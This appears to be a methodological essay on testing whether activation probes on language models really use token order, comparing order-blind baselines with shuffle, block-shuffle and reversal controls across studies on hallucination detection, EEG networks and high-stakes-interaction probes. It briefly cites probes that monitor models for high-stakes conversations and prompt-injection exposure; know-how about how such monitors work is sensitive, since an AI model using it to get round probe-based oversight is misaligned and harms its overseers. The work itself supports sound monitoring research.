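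A maximum stops being order-blind if it covers only part of the sequence, because shuffling can move a large value into or out of that part. The same is true if the values are smoothed first. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a probe that takes the maximum of rolling 40-token averages. Each average depends on which tokens are neighbours, so shuffling can change the result.

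### Invariant baselines from weak to strong

**Mean.** The simplest baseline averages the activations and fits a linear probe to the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* instead scores every token and averages the scores. For a given set of linear weights, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activations. The results differ if each score passes through a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid before averaging, but both methods ignore order.

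Taking the maximum score in the window works well for a brief signal at an unpredictable position, but it does worse than the mean when the evidence is weak and spread over many positions. Neither baseline is always stronger, so it makes sense to run both.

Adding variance to the mean lets the baseline also detect classes that differ in how much their values fluctuate. *Never a Dull Moment* (Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher, 2023) tested this baseline on 128 time-series classification problems from a standard archive. A linear classifier that used only the mean and standard deviation of each series beat chance on 69 of them and reached 100% accuracy on two. One of those two was to tell a younger actor from an older one by tracking a hand as it moved into a gun pose. The younger actor's hand coordinate had a lower mean and varied less, which fits with a shorter body and arm.

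Henderson and colleagues then added 22 features, many of them sensitive to order. Accuracy rose by an average of 33.7 percentage points over the 124 problems where they could calculate the features, but on 45 of these the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the added features describe the shape of the distribution, so the average improvement doesn't come from order alone. The researchers suggest strengthening the baseline with higher moments, which measure properties such as skew.

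**Sorted values.** When each position supplies one number, sorting the window discards only the order. A linear probe on the sorted values has one weight per rank. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the top rank gives the maximum. This probe has the same number of weights as a linear sequence probe with one weight per position.

Sorting works less well on activation vectors, which have no natural ranking. A researcher can sort each component separately, but this discards the information about which values came from the same position. For example, a window containing (0,0) and (1,1) becomes identical to one containing (0,1) and (1,0). Sorting the outputs of a one-position probe avoids this problem but keeps only what that probe extracted.

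**Deep Sets.** Zaheer and colleagues introduced this neural network in 2017. It applies the same small network φ to each position, adds up the results and passes the total to a second network ρ:

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_K)).

Deep Sets applies φ to each vector in the window, adds the results and passes the sum to ρ, so its output doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. If φ returns a value and its square, ρ can calculate the mean and variance. If φ multiplies the two components of a vector, the sums for the two windows in the sorting example are 1 and 0, so the network can separate them. With wide enough networks, Deep Sets can approximate any continuous order-blind function of a fixed-length window. This makes it the strongest order-blind baseline in principle, although it may overfit on small datasets.

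**Attention pooling without a position term.** The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues used scores the activation vector at each position with a learned query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights of an average. Moving an activation vector to another position doesn't change its weight, so the output stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes every activation through a shared network and then uses several queries, or heads, so its probe is also order-blind. This kind of attention pooling is a case of Deep Sets because each weighted average is one sum over positions divided by another.

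In EleutherAI's version, each head's position term is a learned number multiplied by the token's place in the text. Training this probe with and without the term would be a closely matched test, since the versions differ by only one parameter per head. But the term can only increase the weights steadily towards one end of the text. If adding it doesn't improve the probe, the label could still depend on order in some other way, such as which values are next to each other.

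McKenzie and colleagues trained six probes on activations from the language model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which significant harm was possible, and the three best probes all ignored order. Attention pooling did best overall, slightly ahead of the mean and of an average weighted by the probe's own scores. The last-token probe did consistently poorly, and the maximum of rolling averages also fell behind. Of the six, only these last two respond to order, and both are too restrictive for their weak results to show that order is useless for the task.

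### How a weak baseline inflates the order gain

Suppose each window contains five independent, normally distributed values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 in positive windows and 1 in negative ones. As before, order carries no information. The mean baseline has an AUROC of 0.5 because both classes are centred on zero. A flexible sequence probe could learn the best possible score, the sum of the squared values, which has an AUROC of 0.923. A researcher who compared this probe with the mean baseline would report an order gain of 0.42 when the true gain is zero.

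Adding the variance to the baseline raises its AUROC to 0.896. This still leaves a spurious gain of 0.027, because the variance is calculated around each window's estimated mean, even though the true mean is known to be zero. A Deep Sets network that learns to square each value would remove this gap. Anything that a sequence probe can calculate and the baseline cannot will look like an order gain, whether or not it involves order.

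One remedy, which Henderson and colleagues also discuss, is to standardise every window so that the classes cannot differ in mean or variance. Differences in skew and other aspects of shape would remain. A more direct remedy is to build the baseline from the sequence probe itself, by removing its position term or training it on shuffled windows, so that both probes can calculate the same functions of each activation.

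The length of the text can also leak into a baseline. The maximum tends to be higher in a longer text, and a sum grows with the number of positions. Length does not depend on order, but it may have little to do with the property of interest. As with a window's position in the text, the researcher can give the length to both probes or use fixed-length windows.

### More capacity does not always help

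Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that giving a probe more capacity can make it perform worse. They compared a logistic regression on the activations from one layer with twelve more elaborate ways to detect hallucinations. The regression had an average AUROC of 0.952 across three language models and three datasets. Eleven of the alternatives scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth had no comparable score because it was a method for transferring a probe between datasets.

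This result concerns capacity and features, not the order of tokens. Most of the alternatives combine or compare layers, and two that borrow from time-series modelling treat the layers as time steps. Several discard most of the activations. One keeps just 12 numbers that describe how the length of the activation vector changes from layer to layer, so its low score of 0.773 is weak evidence about the effect of extra capacity.

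Separate regressions on the layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth averaged 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934, but a probe that joined the activations from all three averaged only 0.870. The joined probe had all the information that the middle layer had, but it also had three times as many weights to fit. For the same reason, a sequence probe that joins the activations at several offsets can score lower than a mean probe even when order carries useful information.

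The score of 0.952 comes from the best layer for each model and dataset, chosen with hindsight, although the middle layer's 0.941 is still higher than any of the eleven alternatives. The experiments used paired factual and hallucinated examples instead of text the models had generated. In a small pilot on generated text, the direction learned from the pairs had an AUROC of 0.477, which is about chance. Lee and colleagues cite other work in which nonlinear probes beat linear ones at detecting hallucinated tokens in freely generated text.

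Still, other recent results also give little reason to expect gains from a more complex probe:

- *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that the AUROCs of linear and neural-network probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.
- *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.
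- In a test by Henderson and colleagues, the task was to identify people with schizophrenia from brain scans. Adding the 22 features increased the number of inputs from 164 to 1,968, with only 166 participants. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, fell from 67.5% to 63.6%.

How a probe is fitted can matter as much as its design. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights, the AUROC of an existing last-layer probe rose from 0.889 to 0.921. EleutherAI found that an attention probe with eight heads beat every mean probe whose weights were fitted with the AdamW optimiser. The mean probes did better when fitted with a different optimiser, LBFGS, and the attention probe then beat them most of the time rather than always.

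Equal tuning for the invariant baseline and the sequence probe should therefore cover optimisers as well as penalties. If the sequence probe has too many weights for the number of examples, the researcher can compress the activations before fitting either probe. *Grounding Probes* does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Keeping the leading k directions reduces the number of parameters to k + 1, from one per activation plus one. Running several invariant baselines and picking one on validation data also helps, since the strongest may depend on the amount of data. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe did best with small training sets, and that the attention probe needed more examples to outperform it.

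### A study whose main statistic ignores order

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* shows how a measure of change over time can end up nearly order-blind. The study predicts wrong answers from a language model's next-token probabilities, without using its activations. Instability at each step is the sum of the entropy of these probabilities and their Jensen-Shannon divergence from those at the previous step. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and the divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed. The main statistic is the highest instability in the whole text.

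The researchers ran two time-structure controls on 300 mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one, they shuffled the instability values after calculating them. In the other, they shuffled the underlying token probabilities and recalculated everything, which changes the divergence because different steps become neighbours. They repeated both controls for the highest instability in the first 50 steps.

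| Statistic | Original AUROC | Probabilities shuffled | Instability values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all steps | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| Maximum over the first 50 steps | 0.664 | 0.641 | 0.617 |

The unchanged 0.657 was guaranteed, so the more informative result in the first row is the drop of only 0.005 when the researchers shuffled the probabilities. Among the paper's other baselines, the maximum entropy, which ignores order, had an AUROC of 0.650 by itself, while the maximum divergence had 0.511. Nearly all of the main statistic's performance on these texts therefore seems to come from how uncertain the model was at its most uncertain step.

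The maximum over the first 50 steps depends on order, and the paper interprets its drops of 0.023 and 0.047 as consistent with a role for temporal organisation. This evidence is weak because the model answered only about 12% of the problems correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the original 0.664 runs from 0.545 to 0.769, and each text had only one random ordering. Even a reliable drop would mainly show that high instability is more informative early in the text than at random steps.

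The paper also reports that accuracy varied with the position of the peak. In a separate set of 100 texts, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter and 14% when it peaked in the second half. Unlike the maximum, peak position depends on the order of the steps, so these figures are more direct evidence about order. But only 14 texts had a late peak, so the 14% represents two correct answers. When peaks were measured within the first 50 steps only, accuracy was still higher for early peaks (54%) than for late ones (28%).

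### Calculating the best possible order-blind score

A trained baseline shows only how well one order-blind classifier performed, and a better one might have matched the probe. Sometimes a researcher can instead calculate an upper bound on the performance of any order-blind method.

When windows are made of discrete events, a researcher can calculate the highest accuracy possible without using order. The researcher groups all test windows that contain the same events the same number of times. An order-blind classifier must give every window in a group the same answer, so it does best by choosing the group's most common label. Suppose one group has 100 windows, 70 of which share a label, and another has 50 windows, whose labels split 20, 15 and 15. The ceiling on accuracy is (70 + 20)/150, or 60%. For AUROC, the best order-blind score for each window is the share of positives in its group.

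An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, used such a ceiling. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions with a login system, in which three failed attempts locked the account and logging out reset the failure count. The text never stated which of six states the user was in, such as logged in or locked out, but the sequence of events determined it. A linear probe read the activations at one position after each event and predicted the current state with 88.6% accuracy.

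Much of that accuracy could have come from knowing which events had occurred. Three failed logins and nothing else always mean a locked account, but a login and a logout lead to different states depending on which came first. On ambiguous cases like this, no method that knew the events but not their order could exceed 60.4%, and the probe scored 80.8%. A classifier trained on word counts from the text reached only 53%. Using it as the baseline would have raised the probe's advantage from 20.4 points to 27.8, but the larger gap could have been due to poor training of the classifier.

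The ceiling can also be higher than order-blind methods would reach, because it uses the test labels to pick the most common label in each group. But the grouping must include everything such a method could use. If the wording or length of a session revealed its state, a ceiling based only on events would be too low.

Because the probe in this experiment read a single position, its score is evidence that the language model had combined the events in order and stored the result there. The score doesn't show that a probe needs a window of activations. The probe did worse than its average in ambiguous cases where the account was either locked or one failure away from being locked. It chose correctly between the two only 50.8% of the time, so it showed no sign that the model had counted the failures.

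Researchers cannot calculate a useful ceiling this way from the activations themselves. Two windows almost never contain exactly the same activations, so each window would form its own group and the ceiling would be 100%. The method suits experiments where the researcher designs the inputs and can make the same events appear in different orders. For ordinary activations, the best substitute is a strong trained baseline.

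## What does shuffling the order test, and what does it leave in place?

A shuffle control should remove the order within a window and leave everything else unchanged, but researchers run it in different ways, which test different things.

### Shuffling the test windows or the training windows too

In a test-only shuffle, the researcher trains the probe on windows in their real order and shuffles only the test windows, which shows whether that trained probe relies on order. In a retrained shuffle, the researcher also shuffles the training and validation windows and fits a new probe with the same architecture, which shows how well that architecture can do without order.

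Shuffling only the test windows and retraining on shuffled windows can lead to opposite conclusions about whether order matters. Suppose every positive window is (1,10) and every negative window is (0,10). The second value never changes, so a linear probe learns to use the first and has an AUROC of 1.0. A test-only shuffle puts the 10 first in half of the windows, and the AUROC falls to 0.625. But a probe trained on shuffled windows can add the two values, get 11 or 10, and score 1.0 again. The order therefore adds no information beyond the values themselves, and the test-only score fell because no training window had a 10 in first position.

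Real activations can behave the same way, because their averages and spread often differ between offsets. A drop in score under a test-only shuffle therefore has two possible causes. The result is easier to interpret if the score does not drop, because the trained probe's performance then doesn't depend on the arrangement.

Retraining the probe on shuffled windows avoids unfamiliar inputs but can make the order gain look too large. A recurrent network has to learn from examples that rearranging a window should not change its answer, whereas Deep Sets has this property built in. If the recurrent network learns it poorly, its shuffled score will be lower than an order-blind method could reach. Drawing a new permutation for each training window in every pass through the data helps, as does averaging the probe's outputs over several permutations of each test window. If a separate order-blind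 baseline still beats the shuffled probe, the researcher should measure the order gain from that baseline instead.

### Each window needs its own permutation

Applying one permutation to every window does not remove the order. A linear probe on concatenated positions computes

f(X) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_K·x_K,

with a separate set of weights for each position. If the same permutation moves the positions in every window, the refitted weights move with them and all the scores stay the same. In the A-before-B task, the weights 3, 1, -1 and -3 gave an AUROC of 1.0. If the researcher rearranges every window so that the old positions appear in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the weights 1, -3, 3 and -1 give exactly the same result. An equal penalty on all the weights makes no difference.

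A recurrent or convolutional probe may do worse after a fixed permutation because it combines nearby positions more easily than distant ones. This drop reflects the probe's architecture, since a fixed permutation is reversible and so removes no information.

When each window gets its own random permutation, every position has the same distribution of contents. The best linear probe then weights all positions equally, which makes it a mean probe. A shuffle gap can therefore come from a single informative offset, as in the earlier example with a signal at only one of five positions, so the best-single-offset baseline is still necessary.

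### Full shuffles, block shuffles and circular shifts

A full shuffle makes every arrangement of the window equally likely. A block shuffle cuts the window into blocks and rearranges them, but keeps the order within each block. A circular shift moves every position along by the same random number of steps, wrapping from the end back to the start.

The 12 windows with one A, one B and two blanks show how much order these methods preserve. The table gives test-only results for two probes, the linear probe for whether A comes before B and a probe for whether A and B are neighbours. Both start at an AUROC of 1.0. The block shuffle swaps the two halves of the window with probability one half, and the circular shift moves the window by zero to three steps.

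| Test windows | A before B | A and B are neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Real order | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full shuffle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block shuffle | 0.583 | 0.833 |
| Circular shift | 0.486 | 0.75 |

The neighbour probe depends entirely on order but still scores 0.833 after the block shuffle, because letters in the same half stay together. A high score after a block shuffle can mean that the probe uses order over short distances. Comparing a full shuffle with block shuffles of several lengths can show the scale at which order matters.

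Circular shifts are useful when the target is also a long recording. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested whether features from eight language models could predict people's brain activity as they followed films, stories or a podcast. Both the features and the brain signals change smoothly, so two unrelated series can appear to match. A full shuffle would make the features jagged, and this control would be too easy to beat. A circular shift keeps the features smooth but breaks their alignment with the recording.

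The real features predicted brain activity slightly better than the shifted ones on average, with a difference in correlation of 0.0023, but they did better in only 27% of comparisons. The shifted control tests whether the two series are aligned, not whether a probe uses the order within a window. Jia's controls also included token-order shuffles and within-story block shuffles. The main comparison used whichever available control scored highest in each case, which favours the controls, just as picking an offset on the test set favours a single-offset baseline.

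### Why one shuffle is not enough

Two random shuffles of the same data give different scores, so a comparison with a single shuffle depends partly on luck. Researchers can repeat the shuffle B times and count the number of shuffles, b, that score at least as high as the real order. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the real order were another random arrangement, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real order and keeps p above zero. If 3 of 199 shuffles score at least as high as the real order, p is 4/200, or 0.02. The lowest possible p is 0.5 with one shuffle, 0.05 with 19 and 0.001 with 999. Retrained controls require a new round of training for each shuffle.

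The null hypothesis behind this p-value is that all arrangements of a window are equally likely, which can be false even when the order adds no information about the label. In the example with (1,10) and (0,10), the 10 always comes second. With enough test windows, the real order would score higher than every test-only shuffle and produce the lowest possible p-value, although I(Y; X | M) is zero. In the retrained version, the shuffled probes would also score 1.0, and p would be 1 because ties count towards b.

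When windows consist of discrete events, a researcher can test I(Y; X | M) = 0 more directly by shuffling labels among windows that have the same contents, as all 12 windows in the A-before-B task do. This keeps the real arrangements and their frequencies, and breaks only their link with the labels. Like the calculated ceiling on order-blind accuracy, this test does not work for ordinary activations.

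### An order control with 150 shuffles

Zare (2026), in *Cross-Cohort Spectral—Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, used this formula in a study of five networks that process EEG. The target was a number that describes how fluctuations in the strength of the alpha rhythm persist over time, so by definition it depends on the order of the measurements.

For four of the networks, including CBraMod and BIOT, a convolutional probe read 60 successive vectors, each summarising four seconds of a recording. Zare trained the probe on real and shuffled sequences from 199 people. He used 150 shuffles and averaged each result over four combinations of data split and random initialisation. The score was R², the share of variation in the target that the probe explains.

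| Network and batch size | Real order | Mean of shuffles | Difference | (1 + b) / (B + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, 128 | 0.225 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.0066 |
| CBraMod, 32 | 0.208 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.0132 |
| BIOT, 128 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.0728 |
| BIOT, 32 | 0.244 | 0.181 | 0.063 | 0.0066 |

For CBraMod at a batch size of 128 (the number of examples in each training step), no shuffle scored as high as the real order, so the last column shows 1/151, the lowest value possible with 150 shuffles. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.033, so a single shuffle could easily have scored 0.118 or 0.184, making the apparent order gain 0.107 or 0.041.

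About two thirds of the R² remained after shuffling, even though the target is defined by temporal order. Each vector still described four seconds of continuous signal, and other features of those four seconds may correlate with the target. So a probe can partly predict a label defined by temporal order without knowing the order of the vectors.

Differences in training length can complicate the comparison. At a batch size of 32, BIOT's order gain was 0.063, but training on the real sequences ran for about 1.52 times as many passes through the data as training on the shuffled ones. Training may have run longer because there was more to learn, or the extra training may itself explain the better score. At a batch size of 128, the gain was only 0.015. In a later check with 12 combinations of split and initialisation, BIOT's estimated gain was positive in 8 at the smaller batch size and 4 at the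 larger. CBraMod's gain was more consistent, positive in 12 and 10 respectively.

The other three networks gave no evidence of an order gain. One of them, LaBraM, did worse than predicting the average for everyone, with or without shuffling, so its comparison is uninformative.

Zare does not treat the values in the last column as true p-values, because real EEG is never in random order. Shuffling also removes drifts in alertness, clusters of artefacts and the similarity between neighbouring segments. The CBraMod result is evidence that the probe benefits from chronological order, but any of these could explain the benefit.

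### How much of a hallucination detector's gain came from order?

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses a retrained shuffle to divide a detector's improvement into parts. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 texts in which language models answered questions, summarised documents or described data. The detector has to label every word, and about 5.6% of the words are in passages annotated as contradicting the source or having no support in it.

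Each word has 33 features. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that checks whether the source supports the sentence, and six from a small language model that estimates how predictable the word is. The main detector is a BiGRU, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. A shuffled version of it is trained and tested on words in random order, with each word keeping its own features and label. All scores are averages over ten training runs.

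| Model | What it adds | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One word at a time, linear | 0.730 | |
| Neural network with similar parameter count | Nonlinearity | 0.765 | 0.035 |
| Shuffled BiGRU | Other words, in random order | 0.791 | 0.026 |
| BiGRU | Real order | 0.840 | 0.049 |

The paper attributes 4.9 of the 11 points (44%) to order. The last step is a good comparison because the two BiGRUs have the same architecture and number of parameters. But the shuffled version still receives a lot of information about order.

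Four features give a word's position in the text or its sentence. Another 12 are running totals, averages or maximums over recent words, or differences between neighbouring values. Two more indicate whether the word is part of a two- or three-word phrase from the source. The researcher calculated all 18 before shuffling, so each word keeps its original values. In principle, the shuffled BiGRU could use the absolute position to recover the original order of the whole text.

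The 4.9 points therefore measure how much a network gains from seeing words in order when it already has many clues about that order. Without those clues, the shuffled network would probably have done worse, so the figure may understate the value of order. It could instead overstate that value if the shuffled BiGRU needed more training, as a transformer, another type of sequence network, did. Longer training raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.796 to 0.827, but the ordered BiGRU's only from 0.840 to 0.843.

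The order gain of 4.9 points has a clear meaning, which is the drop in score when only the order is removed. Calling it "44% of the advantage" is harder to defend because the percentage depends on the sequence in which the components were added. Suppose a linear model that read each word with its neighbours in real order had scored 0.82. If the neighbours and their order were added first, they would be credited with 9.0 points and nonlinearity with 2.0, instead of 7.5 and 3.5. Neither division is more correct, since the gain from one component can depend on which others are already included.

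Much of the gain may also come from information about which words are close together. Hallucinated words come in runs with a median length of five. After a hallucinated word, the next word is hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word. A detector can therefore improve by smoothing its evidence over neighbouring words, regardless of their order. A full shuffle removes this benefit too, because it scatters the neighbours. A convolutional network that combines only nearby words scored 0.813, three quarters of the way from the logistic regression to the BiGRU. The paper's one-directional networks give evidence about the effect of reading direction rather than closeness. Comparing the BiGRU with an order-blind average over each word's immediate neighbours would help to separate the effect of closeness from that of order.

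All these results concern features of the text, not activations of the model that wrote it. The paper tests activations separately, on texts from two of the models:

| Detector | LLaMA-2-7B texts | Mistral-7B texts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| BiGRU on activations | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| BiGRU on the 33 features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| BiGRU on both | 0.748 | 0.793 |

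The paper takes the improvement from the linear probe to the BiGRU as evidence of temporal structure in the activations. But the comparison has no shuffled BiGRU, so the gains of 0.094 and 0.057 could come from nonlinearity, from access to other words or from order. The 44% figure therefore cannot be carried over to probes that read activations. A poor choice of layer does not seem to explain the low scores. In a smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, the best of all 32 layers gave 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a BiGRU, even with the layer chosen on the test set.

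### When the shuffle changes the target

In the hallucination study, each label moved with its word, so the shuffled network still had to predict the same labels. When a model predicts the next item in a sequence, shuffling changes what it has to predict. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* describes a reasoning text as a path through a small number of hidden states, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next sentence's activations. An encoder first compresses the activations. The researchers compare the model's predictions with those from a single linear rule.

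They then shuffled the sentences within each text and refitted the state model, but kept the encoder trained on the real order. Across six language models and two sets of mathematics problems, the state model's R² was higher than the single rule's by 0.035 to 0.116 in the real order. After shuffling, it was lower in all 12 cases, by 0.047 to 0.437.

This result is good evidence that the activations of successive sentences are related, which is expected because each sentence continues from the last. A shuffle replaces the next sentence with a random one from the same text, so a model built to predict the next activation no longer has the real one to predict. The result does not show that order helps to predict a separate label, such as whether the final answer is correct.

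A model with several rules can always reproduce the single rule, so with ideal fitting it should do no worse and the values should not be negative. A deficit as large as 0.437 suggests that the model assigned sentences to the wrong states or fitted noise. The fixed encoder may also contribute to the deficit, because it was trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. In a separate control, the researchers retrained the encoder without this objective and still found differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones. That control used the real sentence order, so it does not explain the negative values.

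The same experiment shows that a measure that seems to depend on order can stay high after the sentences are shuffled. For the ordinary version of Llama-8B on one of the problem sets, the average stay in a state lasted 6.48 sentences in the real order and 4.55 in random order. Long stays occur by chance when one state is common. If two random sentences from a text share a state 78% of the time, stays in a randomly ordered text average about 4.5 sentences. The useful measure is therefore how much longer stays last in the real order than in random order.

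### Order that survives inside the activations

The RAGTruth features carried explicit position numbers through the shuffle. Activations can also carry position information, though less visibly. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* using RoBERTa, which adds a learned vector for each position to its input. A linear regression on a word's final-layer activations predicted its position in the sentence with an R² of 0.68. The regression was tested on words absent from its training data, so it could not just memorise where particular words tend to occur. For a version of RoBERTa without position vectors, R² was 0.03.

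A flexible probe, even an order-blind one such as Deep Sets, could use this information to undo part of a shuffle. The shuffled score would then be too high as a measure of performance without order, and the order gain would be too small.

How much this matters depends on how precise the position information is. The sentences had at most 30 words. If positions were spread evenly from 1 to 30, an R² of 0.68 would leave a typical error of about five words. That is precise enough to tell the beginning of a sentence from the end, but not to put eight adjacent words in order. Other models may encode position differently, so it is worth measuring this for each one by training a regression to predict the offset from a single activation vector. If the regression succeeds, a partial remedy is to subtract the average activation at each offset, calculated on the training data, before running both the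 ordered and shuffled probes. More complex traces of position may remain.

An activation also contains information about the words before it. In the login experiment, a single vector reflected the order of earlier events. Shuffling the activations would move this vector without changing it. An order gain of zero therefore means that the order of the activations in the window adds nothing for that probe, but the language model may still have relied heavily on word order to compute them.

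### Shuffling the text and rerunning the model

A researcher can also shuffle the text itself and run the language model on it again. This changes every activation that depends on context, because each word now has different words before it. It also produces text unlike most of the model's training data, and the original label may no longer apply. For example, a shuffled argument is not clearly valid or invalid. A drop in the probe's score can come from any of these changes, so this test does not measure the same thing as shuffling stored activations.

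Even shuffled text can contain traces of the original order. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on sentences with shuffled words and found that they did almost as well as normal models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, which seemed to suggest that word order mattered little. Ravishankar and colleagues pointed out that the words were shuffled before the text was split into tokens. The tokens within each word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the models could learn from them how neighbouring positions relate.

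Some order information remained even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the tokens themselves. They traced this information to a link between a sentence's length and the words it contains, and it disappeared when they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus. Short sentences also keep some original word pairs by chance. In a random arrangement of K items, a given neighbouring pair stays together in the same order with probability 1/K, which is 25% for four items and 5% for 20.

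Sinha and colleagues' procedure also moved every word to a new position. In a window of two positions, that rule would always swap the two, and a refitted linear probe can undo a fixed permutation like this.

The effect of shuffling also depended on the task. The average gap between normally trained and shuffled models was 3.3 points on the GLUE tasks but 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context, such as working out which of two people a pronoun refers to. A small effect on one benchmark may just mean that the benchmark has cues other than order.

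In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) shuffled the input to a model trained on normal text. The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the next words better. Barenholtz calculated how much earlier context reduced perplexity, then subtracted the reduction produced by the same words in scrambled order. Across ten collections of text, the remaining benefit at a distance of d tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/d.

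On random tokens with no meaningful order, perplexity still fell steadily as the context grew, and the curve resembled the one for real language. Subtracting the scrambled baseline removed this misleading pattern and left a benefit near zero. The baseline did not work at very short distances, because one or two tokens cannot be usefully scrambled, so Barenholtz fitted the curve only from ten tokens onwards. A smaller repeat that averaged 20 scrambles for each passage gave the same average rate of decline and steadier fits, which suggests that the individual scrambles had added noise.

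This is still a test-only shuffle, with the language model in place of the probe. Scrambled text lacks the information in the original order, but a model trained on normal sentences may also perform worse because the input is unlike its training text. Subtracting the scrambled result counts both effects as a benefit of order. Training another language model on scrambled text could help separate them, but it would take far more compute than refitting a probe.

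## What does reversing the order show that shuffling does not?

Shuffling a window changes which values are neighbours, the size of the steps between them, and whether each step rises or falls. Reversing it keeps the same neighbours and step sizes, and flips only the direction. For example, the window 1, 2, 4, 7 has steps of +1, +2 and +3. Reversed, it becomes 7, 4, 2, 1, with steps of -3, -2 and -1. A shuffle might give 4, 1, 7, 2, with steps of -3, +6 and -5.

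If a probe keeps its score on reversed windows but loses it on shuffled ones, it is probably using smoothness or adjacency rather than direction. Shuffling lowered the scores of both the A-before-B probe and the neighbour probe from 1.0 to 0.5, but reversal lowered the first to 0.0 and left the second at 1.0. One exception is a probe that reads only the middle position of an odd-length window. It shows the same pattern because reversal leaves that position in place, so the best-single-offset baseline is still necessary.

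### When retraining makes the control empty

Reversal is a fixed permutation, so a linear probe retrained on the reversed, concatenated positions can undo it by putting its weights in the opposite order. The AUROC therefore stays the same even if the label depends entirely on temporal direction.

Other architectures can be mirrored too. This means flipping the filters of a convolutional probe, changing the sign of the position term in EleutherAI's attention probe, or swapping the forward and backward parts of a bidirectional recurrent network. The recurrent network's score may change slightly after retraining because of random initialisation, but this is not evidence about direction.

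Retraining on reversed windows is more informative for a network that reads in only one direction, because its weights cannot be mirrored. Reversing only the test windows works for any sequence probe, including a linear one, because the weights stay fixed.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) used both designs. They fine-tuned language models to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, from either its text or images of its pages. They then reversed the order of the sections or pages to test whether the models relied on positional shortcuts.

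| Training order | Test order | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Original | Reversed | 64.9% | 66.1% |

Training and testing on reversed papers lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for text and 1.2 for page images. With about 2,500 test papers, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so differences this small could be due to chance. A retrained model could also learn to use the introduction's new position at the end of the input, so this comparison does not rule out a positional shortcut.

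Reversing only the test papers is a better check for such shortcuts. Accuracy was then 2.1 points lower for text and 2.3 lower for images, although this test used only about half as many papers. Konan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely merely on cues in early sections or pages, which fits with accuracies well above the 50% expected from guessing. They also call the image model especially insensitive to order, but its accuracy fell about as much as the text model's. Reversal left the words within each section and the layout of each page intact, so the experiment tests only the order of large blocks.

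### Why a score below 0.5 means more than a score of 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 on reversed windows means that the probe still separates the classes but ranks them the wrong way round. This is strong evidence that its score depends on temporal direction. If reversal only removed information or made the windows unfamiliar, the probe would usually separate the classes less well, and its AUROC would move towards 0.5.

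However, reversing the order does not show that the probe combines several positions. The single-offset probe that scored 0.875 on the A-before-B task falls to 0.125 on reversed windows, because it reads the original last position, where a B is evidence for a positive label and an A is evidence for a negative one.

The reversed score also does not show that direction adds information beyond the contents. Suppose every positive window is (2,5) and every negative window is (1,6). A linear probe that subtracts the second value from the first scores positives -3 and negatives -5, for an AUROC of 1.0. On reversed windows the scores are 3 and 5, and the AUROC is 0.0. This shows that the probe uses direction, but an order-blind probe could separate the classes perfectly using the maximum value in each window.

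A fall to 0.5 is harder to interpret. A probe that reads only the last position will score 0.5 if the first position contains noise, because reversal puts the noise where the signal was. A probe that uses both contents and direction can also score 0.5, if the two cancel out on reversed windows.

### Splitting the score

A researcher can look for this cancellation by dividing each window's score s(X) into two parts:

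- symmetric part = (s(X) + s(reversed X)) / 2
- antisymmetric part = (s(X) − s(reversed X)) / 2

The original score is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Reversing the window leaves the symmetric part unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part. The researcher computes a separate AUROC for each part, using the original labels and without retraining the probe.

For a linear probe, the split applies directly to the weights. If four positions have weights 4, 2, 0 and -2, the symmetric part has weights 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up the window. The antisymmetric part has weights 3, 1, -1 and -3, the same as the A-before-B probe.

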